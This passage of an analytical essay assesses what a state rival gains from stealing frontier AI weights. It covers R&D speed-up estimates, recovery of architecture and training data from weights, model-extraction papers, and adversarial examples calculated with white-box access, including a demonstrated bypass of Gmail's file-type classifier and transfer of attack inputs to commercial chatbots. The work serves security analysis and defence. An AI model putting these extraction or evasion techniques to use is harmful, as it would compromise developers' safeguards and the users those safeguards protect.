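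The best evidence on the size of the effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, unusual access to internal data and staff. According to long extracts quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

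Anthropic staff using its best internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. If the overall pace only doubled, most of those gains did not turn into better models. Still, the polls are some evidence that the newest internal model is more useful to researchers than the one before it.

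Anthropic has been more cautious about the doubling. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two documents that the company issued a day apart in November. In the first, Anthropic says that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In the second, an amended prospectus, it says that the company has met the threshold, but it bases this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed from current ones. Anthropic has therefore acted as if the doubling is coming without finding that its current models have produced a sustained one.

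This is more compatible with METR's estimate than it looks. The index of test scores that METR used had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. If AI caused 60 percent of that acceleration, a share chosen here for illustration, then AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.5 times the earlier rate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gave the company less benefit of the doubt and found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

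Even a model that truly doubled the speed of research would less than double a thief's speed, because the thief already has AI of its own. In Dean's forecast for December 2026, AI doubles the speed of research at the leading American company and makes the leading Chinese one 1.5 times as fast. Over six months, the Chinese company would make as much progress as it would in nine months without AI. With the American model, it would make at most 12 months' worth, a gain of three months. With Banerjee's model, which makes research five times as fast, it would make 30 months' worth, a gain of 21.

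The rival would also need more than the weights to get the full effect. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, so the rival would need good researchers. It would also need chips, both for experiments and for running the agents. It would probably lack some know-how too. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that publishing what drives the speed-up could hand others "a roadmap" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). A rival with only the weights would presumably not have that roadmap.

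On the evidence from 2026, the main advantage of stealing an unreleased model is getting it earlier. METR's report lists an internal model that finished training in July but was still unreleased in early November. If a thief had taken it in July and needed six weeks to get it running, a four-month lag after release would have given a lead of at least five and a half months. That would change quickly if AI began to make research five times faster, and METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next 12 months.

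Efforts to slow AI down could make unreleased models more attractive to steal. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models and will wait 14 days before using any new one to improve future models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended 60 to 90 days. A thief would not have to wait, so it could use the model for research before its owner did. It would need to move very fast to do this under a 14-day rule, but under a 90-day rule it could take two months to get started and still be first.

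That is a reason to improve security before lengthening the delay. Anthropic seems to be doing some of this, since Amodei said that postponing the training of its next model had freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

### The AI 2027 forecast of a theft

Dean wrote his forecast as a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In the scenario, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's most advanced model in early 2027. The American government learns of the theft within a month and helps OpenBrain tighten its security. That security reaches RAND's highest level at the end of the year.

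The forecast draws on polls at security workshops. In November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents, or 78 percent, agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030, and two disagreed. The respondents were few and had chosen to attend a workshop on AI security, so their answers are weak evidence of what security specialists in general believe. The poll's deadline of 2030 is also much later than Dean's own date of early 2027.

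By early December 2026, several of Dean's intermediate predictions had come close. He expected OpenBrain to be at level 3 by then, and the unverified report in Daily Sabah placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below it. He predicted a twofold research speed-up for December, which matches METR's central estimate for October. Thezvi reads METR's findings as putting the world several months ahead of the scenario, but METR's range is too wide to give much confidence in that. Dean forecast a speed-up of 1.3 for December 2025, and on his timeline a speed-up of 3 would come in early 2027.

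He may have overestimated China's need to steal. He assumed that, until the theft, Chinese developers would stay about six months behind the best American models, including unreleased ones. Epoch found a shorter average lag of four months for open-weight models, and most of the leading ones are Chinese. But Epoch compared only announced models, and the gap to the best internal models could easily be six months or more.

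No such theft has been publicly reported, and the date Dean predicted for one has not yet arrived. His assumption that the government would discover it quickly is more doubtful than the date. Ten workshop participants gave the government a 46.9 percent chance of finding out within a month, and Dean raised that figure because he expected officials to be watching closely by then. The SolarWinds attackers went undetected for about 14 months. If detection took that long, a thief who took an unreleased model could use it for the whole period of its lead over free models before the owner learned of the theft.

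## Which design choices the weights reveal

A rival can run a copied model without knowing how its owner built it. The shapes of the weight files give away most of the architecture. With more work, an analyst can infer some of the training data and some of the traits that the developer added in post-training, especially by comparing two checkpoints. Training recipes, data pipelines, reinforcement-learning environments and failed experiments mostly stay hidden. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever succeeded. An environment is the collection of tasks, tools and automatic graders in which it practises.)

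### What the shapes of the files show

A weight file stores a model's weights in matrices, which are grids of numbers, and normally labels each matrix and gives its dimensions. The easiest to interpret is the output matrix, at the end of a language model. By that point the model has turned the text so far into a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. The output matrix converts the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, so it has one row for each token and one column for each number in the list. In the smallest LLaMA model it has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, so the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and the width is 4,096.

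A commenter on Banerjee's essay pointed out that a list of numbers is harder to interpret than a file that preserves the model's structure. Suppose a thief has the LLaMA matrix only as an unbroken list of 131,072,000 numbers. The matrix could be 32,000 by 4,096, 16,000 by 8,192, or many other sizes. A thief who also has the tokenizer knows that there are 32,000 tokens and can divide to get a width of 4,096. The same width appears in every layer, so the thief can check the answer.

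OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 with a description of its design, so it is easy to see what the files reveal. The model is a mixture of experts, which means each layer contains many alternative blocks (the experts) and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Its attention mechanism computes queries for each token and compares them with keys from the earlier text.

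| Design choice | gpt-oss-120b | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 201,088 tokens | Rows of the output matrix |
| Layers | 36 | Number of times the same set of matrices repeats |
| Experts in each layer | 128 | Number of expert blocks, which equals the number of router outputs |
| Attention type | Eight queries share one key | The query matrix is eight times the size of the key matrix |
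| Total parameters | 117 billion | Count of all the numbers |
| Experts active for each token | 4 | In the code or settings, not in the shapes |

The vocabulary size is from the model card that OpenAI released with the weights, and the other values are from OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss*. The last row gives a value that the shapes don't reveal. The router scores all 128 experts, and its dimensions don't indicate that the model uses only the top four. A thief without the code could find this number with a little extra work, by trying different values and seeing which gives the best answers.

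Some design choices can be inferred only from a missing matrix. Raschka's *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss* explains that OpenAI's GPT-2 had a learned table for the positions of tokens, while gpt-oss uses a fixed mathematical rotation. The rotation has no learned numbers, so it adds nothing to the weights file. An engineer who noticed the missing table would probably guess that the model uses rotation, since the method is common.

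A more valuable example is looping, in which a model runs the same layers more than once. Raschka describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model that passes text through its 22 layers twice, which gives it 44 layers of computation from 22 stored layers. In September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also uses looping. OpenAI has not confirmed this, though Raschka thinks it highly likely. Someone with Astra's weights could test the report by running the model with different numbers of loops. Looping is already published, but the rival would learn that OpenAI found it worth using in its best model, which could save the rival a lot of experiments.

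### When outsiders recovered a model's width

Developers have treated even a model's width as confidential. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that customers could work it out from the model's answers.

Their method uses the fact that a model computes its thousands of token scores from a much shorter list of numbers, whose length is the model's width. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a width of one, and its output matrix is the single column 1, 2, 3. Its three scores for any prompt are a multiple of that column, such as 2, 4, 6 or 0.5, 1, 1.5. If each set of scores is plotted as a point, the points all lie on one line. With a width of two, they would lie on a plane. An outsider who collects enough complete sets of scores can find a width in the thousands the same way, by counting the dimensions the points span.

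The researchers first tried this on six open models. In five cases they got the width right to within one. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions. With OpenAI's permission they then tested five of its commercial models and found widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, all of which OpenAI confirmed. For less than $20 they also recovered the whole output matrix of ada and babbage, apart from an unavoidable mathematical ambiguity. Finding the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 for one and $800 for the other. OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish those two widths.

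The attack relied on options that let customers see and adjust the scores of likely tokens. OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it beyond the last layer. A later paper, *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026), looks one layer deeper and finds that an outsider can sometimes detect a bottleneck there, where the model passes information through fewer dimensions than its width.

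The output matrix makes up about 2 percent of the smallest LLaMA model. A thief also has the other 98 percent, so these changes protect nothing once the weights are stolen. The responder can assume that the rival knows the architecture.

### What two checkpoints give away

Training data is much harder to recover than architecture, but the small layer from the first section shows why it is possible. The training step there changed three of the layer's numbers by −0.05, −0.10 and −0.05, each in proportion to the input that the number multiplies. The layer adds the last number directly, so its input always counts as 1. Anyone who has the numbers from before and after the step can therefore work out that the other inputs were 1 and 2.

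In a real training run, an enormous number of these changes add up in the same weights, and nobody can separate them again. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, instead looked for other texts that would together produce about the same change. They started with a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, which had been trained further on a narrower set of examples. For each text in a large public collection, they calculated the direction in which training on it would push the base model's weights. They then picked 1,000 texts whose combined push pointed towards the fine-tuned version and trained the base model on those.

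| Task | Random texts | Selected texts | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news into 4 topics | 65.6% correct | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 classes | 40.2% correct | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Predicting web text (perplexity, where lower is better) | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

The selected texts were substitutes for the original training data. For the classification tasks they came from Wikipedia, and by the researchers' measure of distance they were barely closer to the real news data than random texts were (1.07 against 1.11). A rival could therefore get data that serves much of the same purpose without learning what the developer had used. The method also requires the base weights and some details of the training procedure.

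In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the proportions in which a developer had mixed different kinds of data. They fine-tuned two small, older models, BERT and GPT-2, on 40 different mixes from each of four datasets, and estimated each mix from the weights before and after. On BERT the estimates were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points per category, compared with 15.4 for always guessing equal shares. On GPT-2 the average error was 10.4 points, a much smaller improvement. The researchers also had samples from the sources of the training data. A rival that didn't know the developer's sources would have to guess them before it could estimate a mix.

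Both methods need the base model and the finished one, so the inventory should show whether the intruder took both. Sometimes the thief can download the base model, as with Miqu, which Mistral had built from Meta's Llama 2.

### Training texts and learned traits

An analyst with the weights can also test whether a developer trained on a particular text. In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026), Yin, Morris and colleagues trained copies of a model further, rewarding them for completing candidate texts. They expected the copies to reproduce texts from the original training data more easily than new ones. They scored the test by how often it ranked a training text above a text the model had never seen, so guessing would score 50 percent.

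The test scored 98.4 percent on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 that had been used to train another model, and 92.4 percent on research papers from an open model's general training stage. It scored only 60.6 percent on a harder set of Wikipedia articles, though the best method that did not alter the weights scored 54.3 percent. A rival could use such a test to check a suspicion, for example that the owner had trained on a competitor's outputs. The rival would need the candidate texts first, so the test can't be used to find a source that nobody has thought of.

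Post-training data is more exposed, because models sometimes repeat it. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, generated a million samples from OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, and compared them with the roughly 939,000 examples in the first stage of its post-training. Many samples closely matched a training example in meaning. One was a maths problem with the same question and answer as the original but different wrong options. A comparison of meaning gave it a similarity of 0.986, while a letter-by-letter comparison gave 0.699, below the usual memorisation threshold of 0.9. The researchers estimate that text matching misses at least nine-tenths of the training data a model reproduces.

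They also trained a base model on the extracted examples and recovered what they call a meaningful amount of the original's performance. Their technique requires control over the exact format of the input, which companies don't normally give customers but which anyone with the weights has. This experiment is probably the most worrying one for a developer that has spent heavily on its post-training examples.

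AI models can now infer some training choices from weights. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the raw weights of small networks and asked what their makers had trained them to do. In one test, Claude had to pick which of two small language models had learned to be sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. Claude chose correctly in all six attempts, which would happen by chance once in 64 times if the attempts were independent. According to Kundu, GPT-6 Astra failed all four attempts at a similar test in an earlier study, but succeeded when it could watch the models process text.

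Claude did much worse at identifying training data. Kundu had trained three models, one each on English, romanised Japanese and the programming language Python, and Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs. It was right about the English model, but the same answer for the other two suggests that it was guessing. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an AI model can name the right dataset without understanding the weights, by guessing a public dataset that people commonly use. A rival that asked an AI to interpret stolen weights would need to check the answers, and might waste months if it didn't.

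### What outsiders learned from gpt-oss

The gpt-oss model card gives little detail about the model's training data, describing it as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. Since anyone can inspect the weights, the model is a useful test of how much more an outsider can learn about the data from them.

*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a post on LessWrong, examines the matrix in which every token has its own row of numbers. About 936 rows contain very small values, which the post attributes to their tokens never occurring in training. Developers often shrink all the weights slightly at each training step, so a row that no text updates gradually shrinks toward zero. Most of these rows belong to reserved markers and to fragments that don't occur in normal text.

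At the other extreme, some of the largest English rows belong to words such as "code", "settings" and "accordingly". The author suggests that reinforcement learning on programming may have come last, or that training may affect words used in reasoning more strongly. Other large rows belong to Chinese phrases from gambling and pornographic websites. OpenAI's GPT-5 uses the same set of tokens, so the author asked it to translate 50 of these phrases. It recognised some, and the author inferred that they had occurred in its training data too. The recognised phrases tended to be more common on GitHub, so OpenAI may have got them there, though the author acknowledges that this isn't proof.

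An outsider therefore learned from one model's weights what to ask another model whose weights are secret. After a theft, the responder should list every product that shares a tokenizer or other components with the stolen model. The outsider learned little about OpenAI's methods from gpt-oss, only some junk phrases and an ambiguous clue about the order of training. But a competitor that had learned more would have had little reason to publish its findings.

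### What mostly stays hidden

The faded rows also show why it is hard to recover a training recipe from the weights. If each step shrinks an unused row by a fraction d, its size after n steps is (1 − d)ⁿ times the original. A row at 37 percent of its original size is equally consistent with 100,000 steps at 0.001 percent shrinkage per step and 10,000 steps at 0.01 percent. To choose between them, an analyst has to know the row's starting size and either the number of steps or the shrinkage per step.

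Researchers have trained programs to predict a model's training settings from its weights. *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (2025) explains that most of these methods need a large collection of other models to learn from. A rival could train thousands of tiny models but not thousands of frontier models, and the patterns found in tiny models might not carry over to a frontier model.

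Other techniques leave nothing to measure directly. Dropout, for example, randomly switches off parts of a network during training. It adds no numbers to the model, so the arrays of weights have the same shapes whether or not the developer used it.

A model's weights do not contain the reinforcement-learning environments it was trained in. Raschka discusses reports that OpenAI bought tens of thousands of Macs so that its models could practise using Mac software. In this kind of training, the model receives a task and a screenshot and chooses a mouse or keyboard action. A program carries out the action and returns a new screenshot, and at the end a grader decides whether the model has succeeded. A thief who copied Astra would get its skill with Macs but none of the tasks or graders. The thief could distil that skill into another model, but would have to build its own environments to go beyond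 Astra's level.

The weights also don't show which alternatives the developers tried and rejected. Nanbeige4.2-3B's developers reported that a third loop brought little benefit for the extra computation. They also found that converting an existing model to loops worked worse than training from scratch, and that letting the two passes share stored intermediate results halved the memory for those results but made the model worse. Someone who had only the weights would not know these results and might repeat all three experiments, which could take a great deal of computing time on a frontier model.

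### RAND's report on algorithmic insights

RAND's 2024 study of weight security largely left algorithmic insights to later work. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) addresses them, drawing on 20 specialists and a literature review. It defines them as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The definition covers discoveries about training, such as new architectures or better ways to clean data, as well as post-training methods and ways to run finished models more efficiently. It excludes raw datasets, the weights themselves and anything already public, unless a developer has built the public idea into a proprietary implementation.

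They describe an insight using six properties. The first four in the table affect how hard the insight is to protect, and the last two affect how much a rival would want it.

| Property | Question | Example or consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How much information does it contain? | An employee can memorise a short trick, but a training pipeline may have tens of thousands of lines of code. |
| Access | How many people need it for their work? | Every additional person is another possible leak. |
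| Medium | Where does it exist? | It may be in code, documents, someone's memory or the weights. |
| Observability | Can outsiders detect it from the system's behaviour? | Answers and response times may hint at an architecture, while a subtle training trick may leave no sign. |
| Transferability | Does it work on other models, hardware or tasks? | The more widely it works, the more a rival can do with it. |
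| Shelf life | How long before someone else discovers it or progress overtakes it? | This may be weeks or years. |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Their example is attention, the idea behind current language models, which is compact enough to leak in a phone call. Weights are at least harder to steal because the file is so large.

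They also distinguish between having a model and being able to make one. A stolen weight file is useful immediately, whereas an insight gives the thief "the capacity to build frontier AI, not merely to use a particular instance". If a rival had stolen the method of training models on human ratings of their answers before its inventors published it, the rival would have had no new model to run, but it could have improved every language model it trained afterwards.

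According to research on AI progress between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain per year. At that rate, a rival whose methods were a year behind could steal all the missing ones and match the owner's results with about a third of the computing power it would otherwise need. A copied model, by contrast, loses much of its value once a comparable one is available for free.

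The owner has to judge a loss of insights by who took them, even more than with a loss of weights. A group without chips, data and engineers could do little with a training method except sell it to someone who has them. A well-equipped Chinese laboratory could use it straight away.

### How much research value a copy has

Banerjee argues that thieves won't learn much about AI research from the weights, which he says reveal "the model architecture but not much else". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can also reveal some of the innovations behind them, though they don't specify which. The two positions partly overlap, since an architecture can itself be an innovation. Banerjee also says in a footnote that a thief might learn more through model inversion, the attempt to reconstruct training data from a model.

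The experiments suggest that Banerjee is too dismissive about post-training data. Barbero and colleagues extracted enough of it to train another model, and Morris and colleagues found usable substitutes for fine-tuning data without seeing any of the originals. But a rival would get only the output of the owner's data pipeline this way. It would not learn how the owner produced or chose the examples, which it would need to know to make better ones.

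He seems to be right about the know-how for building the next model. None of these experiments recovered a full training recipe, a reinforcement-learning environment or the results of failed tests. Architecture, which is the easiest part to learn from weights, may also matter less than the rest. Raschka thinks Astra performs well mainly because of better training recipes and data, whether or not it uses loops.

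All of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the ones a state would want to steal. The experiments on recovering data used models with at most 13 billion parameters. A trillion-parameter model can memorise more, which would help the thief, but its developer also trains it in more stages on far more data, which would make the traces harder to separate. Nobody has published a test at that scale, so a responder should allow for a rival that can recover more than these researchers did.

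Banerjee makes one exception that could change the assessment. If OpenAI trained a model on its own internal documents, he argues, a thief could get the company's secrets by asking the model. The reader who commented on his essay doubted that such documents are in the training data, and pointed out that current models don't explain how they were trained. That may be true of public models, but a developer might be more willing to train an internal research assistant on its own code and notes. The finding that models repeat their post-training data makes this riskier than it looked. Outsiders can't tell whether any company has done so, but the responder can ask the people who trained the model. If they did use internal documents, the inventory should count those documents as exposed even if the intruder never opened them.

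If the training data contained no such documents, an owner that loses only its weights keeps most of its lead in methods. But Banerjee thinks anyone capable of stealing the weights has probably taken many of the company's algorithmic secrets too. If so, the rival's next model will depend more on what else the intruder obtained than on the copied weights.

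## Which weaknesses a rival can find by inspecting the model

A copied model also lets the rival search privately for mistakes in the owner's current products. A neural network can give a wrong answer to an input that differs only slightly from one it handles correctly. Researchers have made such inputs, called adversarial examples, for images, speech and text. Anyone can find one by trial and error, but white-box access lets the rival calculate one.

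### Calculating a mistake

Suppose an image classifier takes four pixels as input, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It multiplies each brightness by a weight, sums the results and adds 0.5. It labels the picture "truck" if the total is above zero and "tree" otherwise.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −3 | 1 | −2 | |
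| Original picture | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 (truck) |
| Altered picture | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.36 | −0.08 (tree) |

A rival can work out from the weights how to change the label. Darkening pixel 1 lowers the score because its weight is positive, and brightening pixel 2 lowers it because its weight is negative. A person would barely notice if all four pixels moved by 0.06, each in the direction that lowers the score, but the score would fall by 0.06 × (2 + 3 + 1 + 2), or 0.48, which is enough to change the label from truck to tree.

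A customer who sees only the label has to guess among the 16 ways to move each of the four pixels up or down by 0.06, only one of which changes the label. The advantage of knowing the weights grows with the size of the picture. If a picture has 10,000 pixels with weights of either 1 or −1, and each pixel is changed by 0.01, random changes mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 1. Someone who knows the weights can choose changes that all shift the score in the same direction, for a total of 100.

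In a real network, the effect of one pixel depends on the rest of the picture. The examiner can still calculate how each pixel affects the error, using the same mathematics that training uses to calculate the effect of each weight. One backward pass through the network gives the effect of every pixel. These effects change as the picture changes, so the examiner usually changes the picture in small steps, recalculating after each one.

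If a service returns exact scores, a customer can estimate how each pixel affects the score by changing one pixel at a time. For a 10,000-pixel picture that takes about 10,000 requests, all of which the developer can log. Someone with a copy of the model can work out the same effects without sending the developer any requests. *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a military communications conference, describes a working replica of a military model as an "operational testbed". A rival can use the replica to develop and test a way past a detection system, and the system's owner sees nothing until the rival uses that method.

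Text and computer files are harder to attack than pictures because they can't be changed by tiny amounts. A word, for example, is either replaced or left alone. But researchers have adapted the calculation to both, and one of their tests involved a widely used service.

### Exact and inexact copies

Gmail sends each attachment to a malware scanner for its file type. A small neural network called Magika helps identify that type. If Magika mistakes a PDF for something else, the wrong scanner examines the file and may miss any malware in it. Google had published Magika's weights, and Gmail was running the same ones, so an outsider had the equivalent of a stolen copy.

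With Google's permission, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues tested how much this helped an attacker (*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, 2025). Most of their work used 1,130 files of 113 types. In the table, success means that the network misidentified a file.

| What the attacker had | Bytes changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights, without having to keep the file usable | 5 | 90% |
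| Exact weights, with the file still working | 13 | 90% |
| One substitute, trained on similar data from a different random start | 10 | 35% |
| Large resources, but not the weights of Google's strengthened model | 50 | 20% |

Having the exact weights clearly helped the attacker. An attacker with only the substitute succeeded much less often, even when changing twice as many bytes as in the first test. The attacker could make up most of the difference by training more substitutes and looking for changes that fooled them all. In a separate demonstration, the researchers used the exact weights to get a malicious PDF past all of Gmail's defences to another of their own accounts. Google has since deployed a strengthened model.

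Nasr and colleagues note that real attackers have very rarely used such calculations against live systems, because there is usually an easier way to get the same result. This is somewhat reassuring for an ordinary company but less so for a developer whose rival is a state, which may want one dependable way past a particular system and can spend months looking for it in private.

A rival's copy may also be slightly inexact. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters as part of studying whether someone could work out a model's weights by measuring a chip's power consumption while the model runs. Using simulated measurements, they reconstructed an image classifier with eight layers and about 550,000 weights, which sorted tiny photographs into ten classes with 84.45 percent accuracy.

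They then attacked the original classifier with adversarial examples made using an exact replica, their imperfect reconstructions, and a substitute they had trained separately on the same kind of photographs. They limited each attack to changing colour values by at most 5 on a scale of 0 to 255. Attacks made with the exact replica succeeded more often than those made with the substitute. Attacks made with a reconstruction succeeded about as often as those made with the exact replica once the reconstruction was based on 5,000 measurements, or 20,000 under a less favourable assumption about what the chip's power consumption reveals, even though some of its weights were still wrong.

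This suggests that a thief who gets a rounded copy of the weights can search for weaknesses almost as well as one who gets the full-precision file. That is likely but not proven, because rounding produces a different pattern of errors from those in the experiment. The experiment also used a very small model. A frontier model with a trillion parameters would have nearly two million times as many weights, and it would write text instead of choosing one of ten labels. The success rates would not carry over to such a model, even if the ranking of the three methods did.

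### How far a weakness carries over

The developer usually has other models in service besides the one the rival copied. A second four-pixel classifier shows why an attack on one model may partly work on another. Suppose it has weights of 1, −2, −2 and −1 and adds 1.9. It also gives the original picture a score of 0.40. The score falls to 0.28 for the altered picture, so the label stays "truck".

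The changes still push the score in the harmful direction, because the two classifiers agree on the sign of three of the four weights. To fool the second classifier, the rival would have to change each pixel by more than 0.20 instead of 0.06. Researchers call this carry-over between models "transfer". *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a study of model-stealing attacks, explains that adversarial examples made on a substitute have a similar chance of fooling the target if the two models are similar.

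Images altered to fool one model sometimes rarely fool another. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tested models that read votes and found some transfer between every pair, but the rate for one pair was only 0.6 percent. Even that figure may be too high, because it counts every error on the altered images. It would include images that the second model would have misread without the alterations, unless the testers removed those images first.

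A low success rate is only safe if the rival can't keep trying. At 0.6 percent, 100 independent attempts have about a 45 percent chance of producing at least one success. A rival with an exact copy of the model can test adversarial examples on it first. Without a copy, the rival has to make those attempts on the real system, where the owner may notice them, and can't easily tell beforehand which will work. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular adversarial example would fool an unseen model.

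How much a stolen model reveals about weaknesses in the developer's other products depends largely on how their models are related to it. If two products share their weights, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do, any flaw in the main model of one is also in the other.

The best evidence on successor models comes from another experiment by Qaiss and colleagues. They kept the first layers of an image model, reset the later ones and retrained the model. The more layers they reset, the less often attacks developed on the retrained model fooled the original, with the success rate falling towards that of attacks developed on a separately trained substitute.

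A developer that makes a new version by further post-training the stolen model should therefore expect many of the old weaknesses to survive. One that trains a successor from scratch should expect fewer to survive, but probably still some. Nasr and colleagues' substitute had started from different random numbers, and attacks made on it still fooled Gmail's model 35 percent of the time. Attacks transferred even less often when the released model had a different architecture from the one in service.

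All of these tests used models that classify images or files. In the best-known transfer test on language models, from 2023, Zou and colleagues found that inputs they had developed on open models often worked on commercial models from OpenAI and Google but almost never on Anthropic's Claude 2. Developers have changed both their models and their safeguards since, so those results are a poor guide to current success rates, but they do show that the rates can differ greatly between companies' models.

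A safeguard classifier that the intruder did not take may be harder to attack than the main model, because the rival must either test attacks on the live service or develop them on a substitute and hope they also work on the real classifier. This advantage may be smaller if the developer made the classifier by retraining the same base model that the rival now has. The responder should find out which base model each classifier came from and treat any that share the stolen model's base as partly exposed.

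### Should a good defence survive inspection?

Many security engineers would object that a system's security shouldn't depend on hiding how it works. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains it, as long as the key remains secret. Cryptographers still follow this rule, now called Kerckhoffs's principle. AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's internet traffic, has a public design, and knowing that design doesn't let anyone read the traffic.

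By this standard, a product that becomes unsafe when somebody reads its weights was badly designed. Openness also helps defenders find flaws. Magika's developers had said they looked forward to adversarial examples from other researchers. Nasr and colleagues could study Gmail's weakness in detail because the weights were public, and Google got a better model as a result.

No known training method gives a neural network this property. Nasr and colleagues write that researchers have failed to solve the problem of adversarial examples in more than a decade of work. A cipher's design is separate from its key, which may be only 32 bytes long and which the owner can replace in a moment. In a neural network, the same weights produce both the abilities and the weaknesses, and the owner can't replace them without more training.

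Mathematical guarantees can partly protect a model whose weights are exposed. In the four-pixel example, the weights' sizes add up to 8 and the picture's score is 0.40. No change smaller than 0.05 per pixel (0.40 ÷ 8) can make the model label the truck a tree, even if the attacker has read the weights. Researchers can prove similar guarantees for some real networks, but these cover only changes up to a certain size, usually a small one, and tend to reduce accuracy. A "small change" is also hard to define for a request written in English.

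The more common way to strengthen a model is adversarial training, in which the developer makes adversarial examples and trains the model to handle them correctly. This can make the model harder to fool. However, *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports tests on image models with 36 architectures in which adversarial examples made on strengthened models transferred to other models significantly better than those made on ordinary ones. If the same is true of language models, a rival that steals a strengthened model can use it to attack the developer's other products more effectively than it could with an ordinary model.

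Google's strengthened model for Gmail comes closer to Kerckhoffs's principle. Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew how Google had trained the model and had similar data, but lacked the weights and a few other secrets. Under those conditions, even a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20 percent of the time. The result depends on the weights staying secret, so a developer could not rely on it after a theft.

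Kerckhoffs's principle is more useful for the system around a network than for the network itself. A developer can require human approval before a model does anything dangerous, or have a second scanner check the files that the first one passes, and these measures can still work when a rival knows the weights. Nasr and colleagues likewise aimed only to make sure that the network was no longer the weakest part of Gmail's defences. A developer that designs its service this way has less to fear from a theft, but it still has to look for the weaknesses that the rival can now find.

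### AI models in captured drones

A developer that sells access over the internet can keep its weights in a guarded building, but an army that puts a model in a drone sends a copy of the weights towards the enemy with every flight. Drones crash and warheads fail to explode, so the enemy can expect to recover some copies.

Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that Russia and Ukraine both routinely use machine vision for the last seconds of a drone attack, after a human operator has chosen the target. In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry said successful AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since the start of the year.

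Ukrainian examiners have published a good deal about the computers in Russian weapons. They have linked the Jetson Orin, a small computer that starts at $249, to four families of these weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

| Weapon | When Ukraine reported it | What Ukraine reported |
|---|---|---|
| V2U attack drone | June 2025 | A Jetson Orin on a Chinese circuit board |
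| Shahed MS001 attack drone | Mid-2025 | A Jetson Orin used to recognise objects |
| S-71M Monochrome cruise missile | August 2026 | A Jetson Orin, which "may indicate" AI |
| Molniya attack drone | August 2026 | An unencrypted Jetson Orin with terrain images and code for selecting targets |

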